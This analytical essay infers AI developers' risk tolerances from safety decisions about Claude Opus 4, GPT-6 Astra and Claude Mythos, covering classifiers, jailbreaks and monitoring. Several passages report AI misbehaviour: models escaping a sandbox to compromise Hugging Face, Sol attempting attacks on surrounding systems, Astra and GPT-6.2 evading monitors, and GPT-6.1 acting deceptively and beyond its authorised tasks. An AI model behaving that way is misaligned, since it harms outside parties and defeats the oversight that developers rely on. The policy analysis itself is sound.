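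Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, while Claude Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

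### The cutoff behind the decision

Under Anthropic's policy, p* is the probability below which the company considers a danger ruled out, but Anthropic gave no figure for it. If p* were 10%, 5% or 1%, K would be 9, 19 or 99. The policy's wording allows for a lower K. Anthropic spoke of ruling out the threshold when it announced its decision, but the policy's test is whether a model is "unlikely" to reach it, even after foreseeable improvements by others. The average reader takes "unlikely" to mean about 20%, which would make K about 4.

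The treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 is also evidence against the strictest standard, 1%, which would have required Anthropic to be 99% sure that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's evidence included two virology scores in the uncertain zone and a trial of at most ten people per group, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The red-teaming and unpublished results may have been strong enough to raise its confidence to 99%, but a standard of 5% or 10% fits the public record better.

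All of this assumes that Anthropic based its decision on the test results, but it may not have. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3, whether or not it had determined by then that this was necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became compulsory and to start improving them through use.

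That practice is valuable even if the model is harmless, so it reduces the loss from a false positive. If the safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $500 million of expected damage from a dangerous model, the cutoff is 20% and K is 4. If the experience of running them is worth $60 million to the company, their net cost is $40 million. The cutoff then falls to 8% and K rises to 11.5, although the developer's view of the danger hasn't changed.

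Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and a temporary restriction while testing continues makes K look higher than it is. But the safeguards have lasted, and Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen them for models that cross the threshold, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole subject.

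*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Later versions have much smaller effects on both. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a system that ran on live traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 refused 0.05% of requests, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous generation added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%.

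An average refusal rate doesn't show which users refusals affect most. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows that false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% when the company retrained its classifiers to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. Biologists would lose far more to false positives than the typical user, although Anthropic exempts some organisations after vetting them. Security also costs money. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it had expected ASL-3 to require.

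Anthropic expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If the classifiers fail on one day in five and work on the rest, they prevent about 80% of the damage from this kind of misuse, which Anthropic considers the most important kind.

That is enough to estimate the damage Anthropic would have to expect from a dangerous model for the classifiers to be worth having. The earlier formula for safeguards gives D = c/(e × p*), with e = 0.8. If running the model for a year costs $1 billion, a figure invented for this example, then c is $237 million for the original classifiers and about $8 million for the newer ones.

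| Rule-out standard (p*) | K | Expected damage (D), original classifiers | Expected damage (D), newer classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $3.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 5% | 19 | $5.9 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1% | 99 | $30 billion | $1.0 billion |

K is the same across each row, but the expected damage differs by a factor of almost 30. With the newer classifiers, a developer could rationally designate a model at a 5% chance that it has the dangerous capability, while believing that even a model with that capability, released without safeguards, had only a one in a thousand chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A low cutoff therefore doesn't show that a developer is especially worried, because the precaution may simply be cheap.

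The dollar figures leave out refused requests, security and delay, all of which would raise D. They also leave out the cost of inventing the classifiers. Anthropic had already spent that money by May 2025, so it no longer counted towards the cost of designating Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic has since written that it developed these methods to comply with its ASL-3 standard. Judging the company by the launch decision alone would miss the more expensive choice it made earlier, before it knew how cheap the safeguards would become.

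Anthropic gave no figure for D. In the safeguards report, it argued that nobody can yet use solid real-world statistics to quantify the risk, and that its policy doesn't require measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". So it was weighing costs against benefits without a number for the main benefit.

### The change to the security standard

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must protect against. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the hardest cases of employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. In its history of the policy,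 Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision.

In the changelog, Anthropic justified the change by saying that the biological threat it has in mind involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thinks they add little to the risk.

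Critics doubted that the change was minor. A large share of the technical staff might have access to systems that process weights, and outside hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own insiders may not be able to stop organised criminals either. A stolen model could also spread widely. Above all, the timing made critics suspect that Anthropic had found it could not meet the old standard by launch day, though they acknowledged that it might have stayed compliant through temporary measures.

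Missing the standard would have had serious consequences for Anthropic, because its policy called for interim protections of equal strength and, if those proved impossible, for deleting the model's weights.

Anthropic's explanation has an odd consequence for K. Suppose a dangerous model would do $5 billion of expected damage. The full package, which includes protection against insiders, costs $400 million and removes 84% of the damage. Without that protection, the package costs $200 million and removes 80%.

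| Safeguards | Cost | Damage prevented | p* | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | $400 million | $4.2 billion | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Package without insider protection | $200 million | $4.0 billion | 5% | 19 |
| Insider protection alone | $200 million | $0.2 billion | 100% | 0 |

Dropping the insider protection doubles K for the remaining safeguards because they cost less than the full package. An outsider who calculated K before and after might conclude that Anthropic had become more cautious, even though it had only removed a safeguard.

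On the critics' reading, the insider protection would have prevented a good deal of harm, but Anthropic gave it up to avoid a delay. If Anthropic thought there was a 10% chance that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, that decision implies that K for the insider protection was at most 9. At 5%, K was at most 19. This upper limit can't be combined with the lower limit from the ASL-3 designation, since the costs differ. Still, a company that adopts the less burdensome protections and drops a more burdensome one is behaving as if it expects fairly modest harm.

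On both accounts, Anthropic didn't think the protection was worth the burden. The accounts differ on whether the benefit was small or the burden of delay was large. It would help a lot to know how many employees the exclusion covers and whether Anthropic's controls met the old standard on the day before the change. Anthropic's explanation is plausible for the biological threat, but it would be more persuasive if the company had made the change months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

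### Warning levels between thresholds

Anthropic had to make a precautionary decision because its threshold describes a full capability that nobody can ethically test from start to finish. A 2026 proposal would add intermediate warning levels below such thresholds. Developers would divide weapon-making into steps and watch for models that remove particular bottlenecks. They might measure how quickly people in an uplift trial complete a task, or how much human correction the model needs. Each level would trigger safeguards the developer had chosen in advance.

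The argument for warning levels is that the existing kind of threshold favours the verdict "not crossed", even when everyone is acting in good faith. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. A rule-out standard is supposed to correct that bias, but the developer still decides, after seeing the results, how much doubt is too much. With warning levels, partial evidence would be enough to require action.

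Like warning levels, the tests in Anthropic's original policy were specified in advance. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024, saying that such tests can miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Warning levels would face the same difficulty, particularly since models already outscore experts on some standard virology questions.

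Whether warning levels would narrow the range for K depends on what developers publish with them. Suppose an outsider puts the prior probability of danger between 5% and 30%, and knows only that the evidence behind a designation favoured danger by between 1 to 1 and 10 to 1. If the developer acts as soon as the evidence reaches that strength, K could be from 0.23 to 19, a factor of about 80. If a warning level reliably corresponded to evidence favouring danger by 3 to 1, the range would shrink to between 0.78 and 6.3, a factor of about 8.

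But a warning level set at, say, an uplift of 2 would give only a score, and converting that score into odds would require error rates that testers have little way of measuring. With such a level, it would have been clear in advance that Claude Opus 4 needed safeguards at an uplift of 2.53 but not at 1.70, and Anthropic would have avoided the awkwardness of applying them to a model that stayed within the published limit. Anthropic would still have had to guess the probability it attached to 2.53.

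## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. Four weeks earlier, it had announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and had stopped some of its staff's work on the model.

Unlike a High rating, a Critical one requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra's rating was for cybersecurity, where a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

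OpenAI had already acted on the possibility of danger in biology. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. This precaution has since become routine, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary.

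OpenAI builds some of that caution into its scoring. It compares its models with experts on four sets of laboratory questions and counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. Astra passed the warning score on three sets with this adjustment and on two without it. An outsider who looked only at the raw scores would underestimate OpenAI's p and so set the lower bound on K too high.

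### From the first warning to the release

The events of August followed an accident that did not involve Astra. In July, OpenAI disclosed that other models had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The models were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

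OpenAI described what it did next in three posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, its post about pacing model development on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

| Date | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Pauses reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks |
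| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Discloses the two-week pause, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers |

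The Critical finding only partly explains the slowdown. In the days before 7 August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has also described its motives in slightly different ways. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems.

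One of the new rules applies a rule-out standard to individual security alerts. Automated monitors watch the most capable models during training and testing, and alert staff to likely violations of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This low cutoff for pausing is justified because stopping one training run for an afternoon does little harm.

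### What Astra could do

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, though OpenAI suspected that some of the material was in its training data. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and it exploited two flaws that nobody had yet reported.

In the most realistic tests, experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it only for safety and validation. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

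Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra separately, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first part of OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's own expert-led tests covered two. OpenAI may have read the definition broadly or had evidence it didn't publish. Either way, the September rating is weak evidence about OpenAI's cost ratio. If OpenAI was even 60% sure that Astra was Critical, the rating implies only that K was at least 0.67.

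### The cutoff on 7 August

The August decision is more useful because OpenAI made it with less evidence. It had a few days of test results and some expert assessments. OpenAI restricted work on Astra then, so its p* for those restrictions was no higher than its p.

| OpenAI's belief on 7 August (p) | Upper bound on p* | Lower bound on K |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
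| 70% | 70% | 0.43 |

"Cannot rule out" would fit the first two rows most naturally. But what OpenAI found later is evidence about what it believed earlier. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's p was 5% or 50%. If OpenAI's estimates are well calibrated, models that it puts at 50% turn out to be Critical ten times as often as models that it puts at 5%. OpenAI went on to rate Astra Critical, so the outsider should now consider 50% ten times as likely as 5%, and a lower bound near 1 more plausible than one near 19. (This assumes that the September rating was correct, which Irregular's results leave in some doubt.)

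GPT-5.6 Sol provides an upper bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated the model High but not Critical, because it could find flaws and build parts of attacks but not carry out whole attacks by itself.

| Belief about Astra on 7 August | Belief about Sol on 9 July | Range for K |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 to 99 |
| 30% | 3% | 2.3 to 32 |
| 10% | 5% | 9 to 19 |

The middle row seems the most reasonable guess, but OpenAI published no probabilities, and the top row is hard to exclude. A range of 1 to 99 is about as precise an estimate as the record supports.

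Even that range assumes the two decisions are comparable, but they differ. OpenAI restricted Astra only in part and for a few weeks while it ran more tests, which makes K look higher than it is. Astra was also still inside the company in August, so a false negative would have meant an escape or a theft, whereas Sol was about to be released to the public, who could misuse it. And the Hugging Face incident came to light in the same month as Sol's release, so OpenAI may have changed its view of the costs between the two decisions.

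### What the delay cost

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. At that rate, it would take in about $3.7 billion in the 27 days between 7 August and 3 September. Most of that would have come from models already on sale. If we assume that 5% to 20% depended on the new model, the delay deferred about $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion in revenue.

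OpenAI didn't lose all of this. A company that wanted Astra for a particular project could start in September and pay the same amount. Existing subscribers kept paying, and in August OpenAI gave some of them an updated version of Sol. Demand was clearly still there after the wait. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September, Astra was using so much computing capacity that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. An earlier release would probably have reached the same capacity limit sooner.

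Some of the money was permanently lost, though. Customers may have moved to a rival and stayed there, and OpenAI has said that its pause carried a competitive cost. Astra was also the company's best public model for only 75 days, until GPT-6.2 replaced it on 17 November. If Astra had come out on 7 August and GPT-6.2's release date had not changed, it would have been the best for 102 days.

The 27-day figure is uncertain. Axios reported that the timing of Astra's release was already unclear before the announcement, and OpenAI would hardly have released a model the day after such worrying results. If a tenth of the deferred revenue was permanently lost, the delay cost OpenAI roughly $20 million to $70 million in sales.

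Monitoring may well cost more than that. OpenAI extended monitoring like that used during development to customers' use of Astra wherever the model operates tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes at "significant compute cost". If that use took $2 billion of computing a year and monitoring added 20%, as OpenAI estimated for development, monitoring would cost $400 million a year. Neither dollar figure is OpenAI's. The company also wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research, but gave no amount.

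Other people bear part of the loss. Security researchers often need to build a harmless demonstration of an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders that OpenAI planned to expand after launch. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. These losses belong in the social ratio, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to care about only some of them.

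### The risk that remained at release

By September, OpenAI was treating the capability as real, so its cutoff for designation no longer mattered. It had to decide whether to release Astra with its existing safeguards or spend longer improving them.

Let R be the expected damage that remains with the safeguards in place, g the share of it that another four weeks of work would remove, and C the cost of waiting. Releasing is the better choice if gR < C, so the decision implies that

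R < C/g.

The table uses a C of $20 million to $70 million, from the estimate of lost sales, and converts R into the chance of a $200 billion disaster.

| Share of remaining risk that four more weeks would remove (g) | Largest R consistent with release | Equivalent chance of a $200 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 million to $140 million | 0.02% to 0.07% |
| 10% | $200 million to $700 million | 0.1% to 0.35% |
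| 1% | $2 billion to $7 billion | 1% to 3.5% |

A company that thinks it has run out of useful improvements can rationally accept 50 times as much risk as one that expects to halve the risk in a month. The evidence OpenAI gave doesn't show which position it was in. Before OpenAI added its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block.

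Other weaknesses remained on launch day. OpenAI warned that its monitor for unauthorised behaviour could miss cases, or step in only after the model had done harm. The monitor did not cover one of the programmers' interfaces, and could not automatically pause certain requests on another. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to hide what it was doing. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

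The limits on R would be higher if OpenAI valued getting Astra to defenders sooner, since that adds to C. They would also be higher if the company counted only part of the damage. If it expected to bear a tenth of the harm and ignored the rest, society's R could be ten times the figure in the table.

The allowed chance also depends on the size of the disaster. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences". For a $5 billion event, the allowed chance in the middle row of the table is 4% to 14%.

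### What the Hugging Face incident changed

The incident could have affected OpenAI's decisions in at least three ways. It could have raised OpenAI's p for Astra, its estimate of how much harm a dangerous model would do, or the importance it gave to that harm.

The first is the least likely, because other models caused the incident and OpenAI based Astra's rating on Astra's own tests. The incident did show that a model could attack an outside company during testing, with no malicious user involved. That is evidence about D, the damage to expect from a capable model without safeguards.

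Suppose stricter controls on training cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the damage from a model that breaks out. If such a model has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, D is $10 million, and the controls are not worth their cost at any p. If the incident persuades the developer that the chance is 2%, D rises to $200 million. The cutoff is then 31% and K is 2.2, even though the developer's values haven't changed.

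OpenAI's new monitoring rules fit this explanation. They apply to training and testing with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. A higher p for Astra would not explain why the rules cover Sol. OpenAI also used the incident to build a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems when given a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned in a later update to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

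But outside pressure was also rising, and it would have affected OpenAI's behaviour in much the same way. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents, and US lawmakers were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). A second accident in August would have hurt OpenAI far more, politically and commercially, than the first did. That raises the private ratio even if the expected damage to everyone else stays the same, and the public record offers no good way to separate the two.

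### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next major safety decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, did not involve a capability threshold. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September and said OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

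K can't be inferred from this decision, because OpenAI was judging whether GPT-6.1 Astra would behave well enough to release, not whether it had a dangerous capability. That is a question about residual risk. The decision's cost was probably of the same order as that of the August delay. Customers waited until 17 November for GPT-6.2, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, but they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. An observer who tracked only High and Critical ratings would have missed the decision.

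With GPT-6.2, OpenAI gave more models its higher ratings, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

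Sol, the cheaper model in each pair, went from High to Critical in two months. Sol had improved, and by November OpenAI had already built the safeguards that a Critical rating requires, so the change need not mean that OpenAI had become more cautious. Reusing those safeguards costs much less than developing them under pressure in August, so L is lower and K is higher for the same harm.

The new safeguards were not stronger in every respect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had to adjust both models' refusals after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High in self-improvement, but doubts that the accompanying precautions would be enough in a serious case.

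### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins and colleagues argued in 2025 that the text of the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any particular measure to reduce risk. If they are right, almost any conduct would be compatible with the framework, so an outsider can learn about OpenAI's cost ratio only from what the company does.

The Astra episode partly supports them. OpenAI chose the safeguards, chose which work to pause, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The framework's strictest promise, to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, applies to a model that has reached Critical. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. It rated Astra Critical four days later, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so it never publicly held that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate at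 the same time.

This is consistent with the framework if the safeguards were in place by 28 August, and OpenAI wrote that they were. OpenAI had also acted on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, which was better than waiting for certainty. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could follow the same sequence and postpone the formal rating until it was ready to release the model.

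OpenAI did, however, take expensive measures and cite the framework to explain them. It encrypted copies of the model, restricted staff access, monitored all of Astra's tool use, and stopped activities that did not meet the new rules. In its announcements, it did not invoke the clause that lets it relax safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Although the framework guarantees little, it can still influence OpenAI because the company has publicly said it will follow it, particularly now that SB 53 makes the framework binding.

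An earlier dispute shows how much room for interpretation the wording leaves, even under that law. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could reach High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it did not believe this model could.

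If the watchdog's reading is correct, OpenAI skipped a required safeguard, which suggests a low K for harm from misaligned models. If OpenAI's reading is correct, it declined to add a safeguard because it thought one of two necessary conditions was absent, and K could be high or low depending on how sure OpenAI was. Six months later, OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's work with tools for detecting misaligned behaviour. This change doesn't show which reading was right in February, because Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face incident had happened in between.

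OpenAI has since proposed firmer rules for the training stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Such documentation could give outsiders a record of how likely OpenAI thought the danger was before it decided to continue, which the August announcements lacked.

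## Anthropic's delayed general release of Claude Mythos, 2026

In the spring of 2026, a few months before OpenAI delayed Astra, Anthropic withheld a new class of models called Mythos from the general public because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's delay followed from a published capability threshold for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's main safety policy has no such threshold.

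### Who had access, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first has Mythos-class models |
| 7 April | Announces Claude Mythos Preview, with access for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Extends access to about 150 more |
| 9 June | Releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Suspends both models after the US government applies export controls |
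| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 to all users |

The February date comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose account of the delay is reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The other dates are from Anthropic's announcements.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the early-access programme. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It needed safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer similar models to everyone,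 and it intended to test those safeguards on a less capable model first.

Anthropic's statements about its progress are hard to reconcile. On 28 May it said it had made "swift progress" and would release Mythos-level models within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Anthropic may have received its last test results that week. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or Anthropic relaxed it.

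Fable 5's safeguards rely mainly on classifiers that flag requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though it temporarily applied to most requests about biology and chemistry. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, so it accepted some residual risk.

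The classifiers also have their own cutoff, which applies to single requests. Anthropic set them to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described this safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. That means a low p* for each request, although Anthropic gave no number.

### A restriction without a threshold

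The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no row for cyberattacks. Two of its four rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers AI that automates research. This version took effect on 8 July, a month after Fable 5's release, though it seems unlikely that Anthropic had a cyber threshold during the episode and deleted it straight afterwards. However, Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents, which may contain cyber criteria.

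Anthropic held Claude Mythos back for at least nine weeks, compared with less than four for Astra, even though the table implies that no probability of dangerous cyber capability would lead Anthropic to act (a cutoff of 100% and a K of zero). Judged by the table alone, OpenAI, with its two cyber levels, would look far more cautious. A developer's real cutoff can be much stricter than the one in its framework, so ranking developers by their frameworks alone could put them in the wrong order.

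The lack of a cyber threshold in the table is also bad for everyone else, because the table doesn't require Anthropic to wait next time, when a rival may be closer or money may be tighter.

Anthropic's conduct doesn't give a useful K either, because by April it can have had little doubt about what Mythos could do. If its p was 95%, restricting the model implies only that K was at least 0.05. The decision is more informative about harm. Waiting makes sense if it avoids more expected harm than it costs, so whatever the delay cost Anthropic is a lower bound on the harm it expected to avoid. (In the earlier formula for safeguards, with p close to 1, eD must be at least c.)

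### What the delay cost

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give revenue by quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half total leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

If Anthropic could have sold Mythos to everyone from 7 April, the delay lasted 63 days. The company earned about $8.0 billion in that time, at the second quarter's average rate. The relevant figure is how much more it would have earned with Mythos on general sale.

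The third quarter is a rough test of general access, because customers had Fable 5 for all of it but for only about three days of the second quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion rise in the previous quarter, when hardly anyone could buy a Mythos-class model. General access produced no obvious jump. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, says demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. Attributing the whole $5.4 billion rise to Fable 5 gives a generous upper estimate of $3.7 billion over 63 days. At the low end, general access might have added 5% to sales, or $0.4 billion.

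Shortages of computing capacity probably reduced the loss from the delay. Particle News reported that demand was already straining Anthropic's supply in the spring. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to take it off subscription plans after two weeks and put it back once capacity allowed. In the third quarter, the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at prices well above its long-term contract rates. If its chips were already busy in April, selling Mythos would mostly have displaced sales of other Claude models.

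Revenue also overstates the loss because serving customers costs money. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after those costs.

Sales to the limited group also affect the estimate. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing, and planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after that. If participants used all of the free credits, serving that usage cost Anthropic about $56 million. If they also bought $100 million of usage (an invented figure), Anthropic made about $44 million on it. This cost and gain nearly cancel, so the table omits both.

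| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales from general access over 63 days | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Share that Anthropic had the capacity to serve | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Profit lost at a 44% margin, and so the least harm avoided | $44 million | $176 million | $1.6 billion |
| The same, if half the lost sales were only deferred | $22 million | $88 million | $0.8 billion |

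The capacity shares are guesses, as is the 10% increase in sales behind the middle column, so the range of roughly $40 million to $1.6 billion is more reliable than any single figure within it. If half the customers who wanted Mythos in April bought it in July instead, the range halves to about $20 million to $0.8 billion. Counting the delay from early February rather than 7 April would raise the low and middle figures by about 40% and nearly double the high one, but it would include the time every developer takes between first having a model and selling it.

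Even the top of the range is small compared with the harm Anthropic was worried about. It equals the expected harm from a 0.8% chance of a $200 billion disaster. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion over 63 days. If it expected an unguarded release to raise that cost by 2% over those 63 days, the delay was worth it by the figures in every column of the table. Anthropic may well have feared something far worse, but the delay alone doesn't show that it did.

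### Amodei's account

On 21 October, Amodei wrote on X that by holding Mythos back Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was one of nine decisions he described as commercially costly, and he gave no figure for the loss. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei also had good reason to present the company's caution as expensive, since Anthropic made its plans to go public official five days later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the general claim in November but linked to the same post as support, so it isn't independent evidence.

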